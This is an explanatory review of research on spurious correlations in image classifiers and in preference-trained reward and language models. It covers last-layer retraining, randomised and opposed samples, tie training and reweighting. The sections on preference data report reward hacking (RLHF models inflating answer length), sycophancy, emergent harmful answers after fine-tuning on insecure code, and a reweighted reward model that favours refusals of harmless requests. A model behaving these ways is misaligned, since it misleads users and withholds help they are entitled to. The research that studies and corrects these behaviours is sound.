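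The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together identified one of 100 classes. Accuracy was 28.5% without the box and 72.9% with it, and the network still predicted the class indicated by the box in 46% of random images. The method also needs separate sets of images with and without the cue.

None of the 2,500 images contained a box, so these experiments don't show that randomised samples fail to correct a trained network.

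### Fine-tuning with the cue randomised

Salman and colleagues tested a randomised cue. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the modified dataset and then adapted the network to other image datasets. To measure how much the network relied on the square, they added it to images the network had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

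When the new dataset contained no squares, the adapted network remained sensitive to them, both when Salman and colleagues trained only a new last layer and, to a lesser extent, when they fine-tuned every layer. The number of original photographs that had contained the square made little difference. The researchers then added squares to the new dataset at random, independently of the class. Training only the last layer left some of the sensitivity, but fine-tuning every layer removed it.

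Training a new last layer on balanced data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model if the rest of the network stays frozen. In one experiment, a network trained on celebrity photographs with too many older men and younger women learned to use gender when judging age. After a new last layer was trained on equal numbers of old and young men and women, the network was still more likely to judge men as old.

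Some of these inherited associations are hard to anticipate, so someone fine-tuning a model is unlikely to randomise the features involved. For example, networks trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. After such a network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, adding a round yellow shape to an image still shifted the network's predictions. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were barely affected.

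Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, fine-tuned every layer and varied the number of images and the strength of the correlation. In one experiment they compared a network pretrained to tell men from women with networks pretrained on other features of faces, such as hats. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 attributes. The gender network was then no more biased than the others on seven attributes and more biased on four.

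The difference disappeared with about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender. With that many photographs, the pretraining no longer mattered, though any bias in the new photographs still affected the model.

To test the effect of that bias, they took a network pretrained on unlabelled images and fine-tuned it to detect bags under the eyes, again with 1,024 photographs. In the test data, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. The table shows the results for different values of this percentage in the fine-tuning data. The false-positive gap is how much more often the network wrongly reported bags under the eyes in men than in women.

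| Women among people with the attribute | Gap, new photographs | Gap, reweighted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 27 points | 34 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 17 points |

Collecting different photographs reduced the gap more than reweighting the existing ones, as expected if variety matters as well as balance. Moving from 20% to 30% barely reduced accuracy with either method. With only 128 photographs, the percentage had to change more to reduce the gap. The bias can therefore fall sharply while some of the correlation remains in the fine-tuning data, but this dataset was small and every layer of the model could change.

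Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since some sensitivity to the yellow square remained even when every layer was trainable. The new images in that case had no squares, whereas gender varied in Wang and Russakovsky's photographs. The two sets of results are consistent if removing the bias requires both new data in which the cue varies and enough trainable layers.

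Keeping ordinary examples in the fine-tuning data can protect a model's other abilities. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two large models that answer questions about images, varying the share of training examples chosen for their spurious correlations from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the models became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation that were absent from training, but less accurate on ordinary examples. The authors suspect that the models may have learned new shortcuts.

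### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's earlier layers, called the encoder, compute features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues propose correcting only the last layer's weights. They first train the whole network on biased data as usual. Then they freeze the encoder, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

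This relies on the encoder already representing the core feature. Their networks' high accuracy on birds against grey backgrounds suggested that the encoder often does, even when the network relies mostly on the background. They found stronger evidence with the stacked pictures described earlier. When the handwritten 0 or 1 on top always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group, but a new classifier trained on the same encoder could still identify the harder digit or item of clothing below with high accuracy.

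To reduce the effect of chance, they trained the last layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also penalised the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero so that the classifier can drop irrelevant features. The CivilComments dataset in the table contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its spurious feature is the mention of identity groups.

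| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group results are close to those of a method that focuses on the worst group throughout training and needs group labels for all the training data. Retraining the last layer needs group labels only for the held-out set and takes minutes, even on a dataset of over a million images.

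Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs with random backgrounds. This improved its accuracy on photographs with random or missing backgrounds. When they mixed in an equal number of original photographs, the network also kept most of its accuracy on originals.

However, the amount of biased data left in the held-out set matters. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned samples separately in the first training set and the held-out set, from 0.05 to 1 (an agreement rate from about 0.95 down to 1/2). Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the first training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was less balanced. The result was close to that of an ordinary network trained from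 the start at the same ratio, especially on CivilComments.

This contradicts *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), which reported substantial gains from retraining on a held-out part of the same biased data. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to a held-out set that was in fact better balanced than the training data. On two other datasets, an unsuitable way of balancing the classes had weakened the original networks, leaving more room for improvement.

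Some methods balance the groups indirectly. One weights each held-out image in proportion to e^(−γq), where q is the first network's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an image with q = 10% counts about 25 times as much as one with q = 90%. Conflicting images tend to have low q, so they gain influence without anyone labelling the background.

A new last layer can't separate features that the encoder has merged. If the encoder outputs only the number c + 2s, where c represents the bird and s the background, then the background counts twice as much as the bird whatever weight the new layer gives that number. If the encoder also outputs s separately, the new layer can subtract 2s and recover c.

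The experiments show the same limitation. When each image showed a digit above a car or truck, and the digit always agreed with the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could no longer reliably read the core feature, the vehicle, from the encoder. They also tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture by retraining its last layer on images redrawn in different artistic styles. On images where shape and texture pointed to different classes, this raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the redrawn images reached 81.4%.

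Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the corrected model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Lubana and colleagues also got poor results with a new last layer, but their results are weaker evidence against the method because they trained the layer on images without the cue instead of balanced ones.

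Even a successful correction leaves the spurious feature in the encoder. Training another last layer on biased data can make the model rely on that feature again, as Deng and colleagues found with hair colour.

### Correcting the output of a frozen encoder

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also freeze the encoder, but change its output before it reaches the new classifier. *NeuronTune* (2025) describes the simplest change, which is to zero out the features identified as biased before retraining the last layer on the rest.

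*Let Samples Speak*, by Li and colleagues, rescales every feature instead. The method calculates the average features of each class and looks for samples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. In their two-class data model, bias-conflicting samples end up there if

(2p − 1)B² > 1,

where B is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core one. At p = 0.95, B² has to exceed 1.11, which is also the point at which the spurious feature initially learns faster in the formula from Fazla and Hashemi. The method can therefore find conflicting samples without labels when the spurious feature is strong, but may miss them when it is weak.

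After splitting each class in two, the method averages the two halves with equal weight to estimate what the class would look like if the spurious feature were balanced. It then learns one scaling factor per feature that moves all samples towards their class's balanced average. Factors for spurious features shrink towards zero, while those for core features stay near one. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the rescaled features. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 20 points on average compared with ordinary training.

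Hard or mislabelled samples can also lie far from their class average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, therefore use other pretrained encoders to find more ways of splitting each class in two. They keep the samples that return to their own class when rescaling removes the difference between the two halves of the split, and train the new classifier on equal numbers of these and ordinary samples. Among the methods they compared that don't use bias labels, this one had the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks.

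Mertia and colleagues correct the output of models trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP. Earlier methods for these models often use a language model to suggest which features might be spurious, then remove the corresponding directions from the image features. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, one such method reduced worst-group accuracy to 3.2%, compared with 38.7% for a plain linear classifier on uncorrected features.

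Part of the problem was that the language model had to infer the spurious features from the class names. One of them, the object next to the car, appeared only because the dataset's makers had pasted it in. Supplying the right descriptions raised accuracy to 17.7%, still worse than doing nothing. The directions for background and object overlapped, so removing them probably left part of the bias in place and damaged information about the car.

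Mertia and colleagues' alternative requires no description of the bias. They look for pairs of images from different classes that the encoder represents as very similar. Of the 986 pairs they selected on UrbanCars, 94.8% shared a background, an object or both, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. They then train a single matrix that multiplies the features to move these pairs apart and bring dissimilar images of the same class together. With a new linear classifier on top, worst-group accuracy reached 81.2%. The selection still depends on how the encoder measures similarity, and two classes that really look alike could produce misleading pairs.

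### Changing the inner layers of a large model

People can't freeze the encoder when they want fine-tuning to teach the model something new, and that fine-tuning can make the model rely more on spurious features. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method that infers a spurious factor from the fine-tuning data without labels, then removes the part of each weight update that would make the model depend on it. The model can still use the factor in legitimate ways that it learned earlier. In one test, fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method eliminated those answers while keeping 98% of the performance gained on the coding task.

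A change to the inner layers can still leave the old mechanism in place. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied two language models that tended to follow hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They trained the models to respond the same way with and without the hint, using four methods that compare either the answers or the models' internal activity. The training set had 1,213 questions, and the hint was wrong in about 80% of them.

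All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less. Gupta and colleagues then examined a small group of components that had carried the hint's influence before training. Replacing these components' activity with their activity on the same question without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints. Doing the same to random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the hint's effect, but the hint still influenced the answer through the same components.

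Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is the intended result when hints contain no information, but a drawback when users' suggestions are often right.

The correction also depended on where the hint appeared, which in training was before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. Gupta and colleagues then varied the hint's position while training with one of the other methods. This extended the correction to hints at the end of the prompt in both models, but in one of them it halved the effect on hints at the start.

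Finally, they fine-tuned the corrected models for 125 steps on ordinary instructions. All of them followed hints more often afterwards, but so did the uncorrected models. For the smaller model, this general increase explained essentially all of the apparent relapse. Anyone who fine-tunes a corrected model again should therefore repeat the tests with randomised cues and compare the result with an uncorrected model given the same extra training.

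## Preference data and language models

Developers often finish training a language model by teaching it which of two answers people prefer. People's choices depend on how good the answers are, but they also correlate with an answer's length, its formatting and whether it agrees with the user. A model trained on these choices can therefore learn to write longer or more flattering answers, whether or not they are better.

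### From pairs of answers to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the answer that an annotator chose and the answer that the annotator rejected. A reward model is a network that gives any answer a score, r. Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

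If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that A is chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the actual choice. This is the logistic loss from the running example, with the margin now equal to the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The core feature is the difference in quality between the two answers, and a typical spurious feature is the difference in length. The agreement rate p is then the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

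In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It uses the same loss, but the score of an answer is

β · ln(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model).

The reference model is the language model as it was before this training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 · ln 4, or about 0.14.

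In open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). This correlation is much weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, but reward models amplify it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between an answer's score and its length (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023).

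For example, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of quality and length, which are unrelated, and that annotators choose the better answer in 60% of pairs and the longer one in 56%. The best-fitting weights are about 0.40 for quality and 0.24 for length, which gives a correlation of 0.51 between score and length. Length makes up a large part of the score, even though it barely predicts any single choice, because quality barely predicts single choices either.

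Language models trained with RLHF learn to exploit the preference for length. On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to open questions, RLHF raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF, though these judges may share the preference for length.

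Other features cause similar problems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting, much as Xiao and colleagues pasted every object twice. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of these pairs. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the models'.

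The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer used it. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

### Balancing pairs by length

The simplest remedy is joint balancing. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. Besides WebGPT, they used Stack, where votes determine which technical answer is preferred, and RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions to be more helpful and the other under instructions to be less helpful.

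| Dataset | Score–length correlation, original | Balanced | Accuracy, original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but on WebGPT it left a reward model that was barely better than guessing. That model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. This doesn't prove that the RLCD model still relied on length, because helpful answers may be longer in that dataset, and a model that scored only helpfulness would then also favour longer answers. Testing whether a model relies on length would require changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

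### Pairing answers across prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates new preference pairs by reusing answers to other prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to grow tomatoes and another asks how to file a tax return, and each has two answers. For the tomato prompt, either tomato answer should beat either tax answer, and the two tax answers count as a tie because they are equally useless. A long, well-formatted tax answer therefore loses to a short tomato answer and ties with a short tax answer. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt becomes less informative about which answer is better, so nobody has to list the misleading features.

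A reward model trained this way reached 84.15% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 80.61% for ordinary training. In a comparison that corrects for length, the language model trained using it won 52.49% of the time, compared with 33.46% for one trained using the ordinary reward model.

A model can pick the winner in these pairs by checking which answer is on topic, so the pairs provide little information about which of two relevant answers is better. The method also cannot randomise agreement with the user, because an off-topic answer, such as one about tax, neither agrees nor disagrees with a user's opinion about tomatoes.

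### Counterfactual pairs that oppose a style

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted each feature directly. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer only. These are opposed samples, since the feature always appears in the worse answer. The researchers then fine-tuned existing reward models on these samples and some ordinary pairs.

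Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the added feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had liked lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. Opposed samples reduced the models' preference for both further, an overcorrection that the formulas for such samples predict. It therefore makes sense to check that a model likes a feature more than people do before using this method.

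The rewriting can also fail if it changes quality as well as style, just as human edits to language inference examples sometimes changed the spurious feature as well as the label.

### Opinions that are independent of the truth

Sycophancy often depends on something in the prompt, so researchers can randomise the prompt and leave the answers alone. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, took claims with known answers from public language datasets. In each prompt, an invented user says that the claim is true or false, and a program picks this opinion without regard to the facts. The correct response depends only on the claim, so the opinion has an agreement rate of 1/2 and a model that repeats it is wrong half the time.

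The fine-tuning data excluded claims that the model could not judge correctly when the prompt contained no opinion. On such claims the model has no core feature to use, so it could learn only to answer at random. After brief fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions less often on new kinds of question, including political and philosophical ones with no agreed answer. Larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed plainly false sums.

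This design is closer to true randomisation than the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues studied, where most of the hints were wrong. Both have the drawback that the model learns to ignore users even when they are right.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

These remedies all change the data. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why collecting more of the same data isn't enough. They analyse DPO for a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, some core and some spurious. Changing the spurious features would not change people's true preferences. They assume that margins stay well below 1, which lets them replace the curve in the logistic loss with a straight line.

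Take one feature of each kind. Let c be +1 if the chosen answer is the better one and −1 if it is the worse one, and let s be +1 if it is the longer one and −1 if it is the shorter one. Write μ_c and μ_s for the averages of c and s, and C for the average of their product. Training on unlimited data then gives weights, measured as changes from the reference model, of

- quality: a = (2/β) · (μ_c − Cμ_s) / (1 − C²)
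- length: b = (2/β) · (μ_s − Cμ_c) / (1 − C²).

Length can gain weight in two ways, each corresponding to a term in the formula for b. Mean bias is the term with μ_s, and it appears when chosen answers are longer on average. Correlation leakage is the term with C, and it appears when better answers tend to be longer or shorter than worse ones. The table sets β = 1 and assumes that annotators choose the better answer 60% of the time, so μ_c = 0.2.

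| Pairs where the chosen answer is longer | Pairs where the better answer is longer | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 56% | 65% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 56% | 80% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.44 | −0.13 |

In the first row, only mean bias operates. In the last row, chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones, but the model still learns to prefer short answers. Better answers tend to be longer in these data, so if annotators choose the longer answer only half the time, they must favour the shorter of two equally good answers. Balancing a dataset by length alone, as in the previous experiments, can therefore create a preference for brevity. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack would fit this.

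The third row is an exception that limits the theorem. Annotators who looked only at quality, and were right 60% of the time, would produce exactly these numbers. They would choose longer answers 56% of the time, but only because better answers are longer, and the two routes cancel. Moya and colleagues allow for such cases by claiming that the weight is nonzero "generically". The exception covers any dataset in which choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on core features that the model can see. If a model still relies on length when it has unlimited data, there must be another cause, such as annotators favouring length or longer answers being better in ways that the model's core features don't capture.

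If the weight isn't zero, more data from the same source won't remove it. Moya and colleagues bound a model's shortfall in use by the sum of two terms. The first comes from estimating the weights on a limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. The second is the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the situation where people use the model, and it doesn't depend on n. The proof assumes that features and weights are bounded and that the training data and the situation of use are not too different.

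A spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlation persists. If the correlation changes, the average log-probability of people's choices changes, to a first approximation, by (β/2) · b times the change in μ_s. In the first row of the table, if people start to prefer the shorter answer in 56% of pairs, μ_s falls from 0.12 to −0.12, and the average log-probability falls by only about 0.03 because the weights are small.

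### Training on ties

The same paper proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Each tie gets a randomly chosen winner and is then used in training like any other pair. A tie is the reverse of a cue-free sample because its answers differ only in the features the model should ignore.

Random labels still affect what the model learns, for the same reason that random backgrounds do. On tied pairs, a model that scores the longer answer 1 point higher has an average loss of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally, so training moves the two scores closer together.

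Let m be the share of ties in the mixture, V the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs and T the same average in ties. If all spurious features vary equally and independently, both in ties and in ordinary pairs, ties multiply the size of the spurious weights by at most

(1 − m)V / ((1 − m)V + mT).

When T = V, this is 1 − m, the factor by which randomised samples reduce a correlation. Ties with larger length differences reduce the weight on length further. If ties differ in length about 2.2 times as much as ordinary pairs, T = 5V, and a mixture with 30% ties cuts the weight on length to 32% of its former size. In the first row of the table, the weight on length falls from 0.24 to 0.08, and the weight on quality stays at 0.40. In the second row, the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.04, and the weight on quality rises from 0.36 to 0.39, close to the 0.40 it would have if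 length played no part.

A dataset of only ties would remove the spurious weight completely but contain no information about quality. The guarantee for ordinary mixtures also requires a technical condition on the data. Ties always reduce the effect of a change in the correlation when there is one spurious feature, but with several, the theorem guarantees only that the effect stays below the worst case for ordinary training.

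Labelling the shorter answer as better in every tied pair would correct the model faster than random labels, but it could overshoot, as with opposed backgrounds. For a model that favours the longer answer by 1 point, the push on the length weight is 0.73 per unit of length with these opposed labels and 0.23 with random ones. Once the model has no length preference, the push is zero with random labels but still 0.50 with opposed ones. Randomly labelled ties also reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

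### Tests with networks and hotels

Moya and colleagues first checked the formulas on linear models, where the spurious weights shrank as predicted. They then trained small neural networks on artificial data that mixed core and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, networks trained without ties were about 25% accurate, and increasing the training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with the larger training sets.

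They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to pick the better of two hotels from descriptions they had written. Quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Spurious features, such as building age and lobby size, did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. The mixtures in the table contain 30% ties. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the best spurious features and the other had the worst. In low-contrast ties, the spurious features followed the small remaining difference in quality.

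| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained on ties saw more data, because the researchers added the ties to the full set of 5,000 ordinary pairs. The extra data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since models trained on the two kinds of tie differed by 10 points when the correlation was reversed. In a separate series of runs, adding more ties had diminishing returns. Accuracy with the correlation reversed rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

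The ties in these experiments were only approximate, because the two hotels could differ slightly in quality. This is encouraging, since exact ties are hard to find. But the researchers knew each hotel's true quality and which features were spurious, and they have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

In practice, annotators judge which answers are equal, and their judgement may have the same flaw as the preference data. Suppose a confident tone impresses them, and they declare a tie when two answers seem equally convincing. Because the tied answers hardly differ in how convincing they seem, training on them barely reduces the model's preference for answers that merely seem right. If one answer is better, a random label also trains the model to give real quality less weight.

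Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality has to be estimated from noisy human feedback or imperfect reward models, but they argue that ties can still transfer the benefit of careful judgement. If experts who check every claim rate two answers as equal, but one looks better at a glance, training on the tie reduces the weight the model gives to that first impression. Tie training can't correct mistakes that the experts also make. It is meant for models that learn the wrong thing from sound preferences, as the game-playing agents did from sound rewards.

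This reply seems right, but it makes the quality of the ties the main practical question. Careful judgements are expensive, and nobody has shown how careful they must be in a realistic dataset.

### Choosing which ties to use

If good ties are hard to obtain, it helps to know which ones affect the model most. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In a log-linear model, a tie's push is proportional to tanh(margin/2), where the margin is the difference between the two scores. This factor is 0.05 at a margin of 0.1, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.96 at a margin of 4.

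Some ties still increase reliance on the spurious features, because the other weights adjust in response to the push. The most precise method therefore calculates how each tie would change the total effect of the spurious features, which requires gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. In log-linear models, this calculation correctly predicted 99.8% of the time whether a tie would raise or lower reliance.

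The method that needs fewer resources trains a model on ordinary pairs, uses it to score both answers in every tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins between the two scores. The researchers prove that this is the best rule based only on margins if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs.

They tested both methods on a new version of the hotel task and on a task where they inserted emojis into real pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The safer answer was always preferred. It usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training, but fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy after training with 500 ties.

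| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 ties with large margins worked better than 750 chosen at random. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool, where both ways of selecting give the same ties. The method that needs fewer resources did about as well as the more demanding one on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

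The researchers made each tie by changing the spurious features of a preferred answer, so they knew that the two versions were about equally good. When annotators declare the ties, a large margin could also reflect a real difference in quality that the annotators missed. Selecting for large margins would then pick out the annotators' mistakes.

### Reweighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

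Wang and colleagues reweighted existing preference pairs instead of adding new ones. They used 74,508 pairs and a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, and defined the bias with the RM-Bench benchmark, which contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in Hard comparisons the wrong answer does, and in Normal comparisons both have the same style.

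The method, called patterning, works in four steps:

1. Train the reward model in the usual way.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its weights that still do well on the training data. Record how the loss on each training pair varies along with the loss on each part of the benchmark. If a pair's loss rises and falls with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
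3. Calculate the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and for these the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.
4. Train a new reward model with these weights.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 66.9% to 66.4%. The table shows accuracy before and after for different kinds of prompt.

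| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

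The overall figures don't show whether the model now relies less on style or has learned a penalty for it that offsets the old preference. In a model that adds up weighted features, the two are equivalent, since reducing the weight on length from 0.24 to zero is the same as subtracting a penalty of 0.24 per unit. But a network can apply the penalty in some situations and not in others, and the separate rows suggest that this one does.

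For chat, the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 61 points to almost nothing, so the model no longer had a net preference for either style. Easy and Hard accuracy were both still about 8 points below Normal accuracy. Style may still affect individual answers in opposite directions that cancel on average, or answers in different styles may be harder to compare. For code, the model relied on style as much as before.

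On harmless requests that sound alarming, the model overcorrected, and its Easy accuracy is now 37 points below its Hard accuracy, so it favours the shorter, plainer answer even when that answer is wrong. The right response to such a request is usually a full answer, and the wrong one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer had beaten a refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining shrank the drop in Easy accuracy on such requests from 44.1 points to 13.3, and kept the overall gain on Hard comparisons.

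A more detailed target, with separate goals for each kind of prompt, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard comparisons but fell by 5.6 on Easy ones. The drop for harmless requests nearly disappeared. However, accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

Patterning does more than penalise length. Its weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with the difference in word count. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and performance on RewardBench 2 fell much more than with patterning. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without changing the data. It achieved a similar gain of up to 13.2 points on Hard comparisons, with a different reward model.

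Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but developers can reuse them. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but only 2.8 in a Llama model.

Neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 is a fully independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. RM-Bench contains every answer in three styles, so a more direct test of reliance would compare the scores that a reward model gives to the three versions of each answer. This would show how much style affects the scores, and in which direction, for each kind of prompt.
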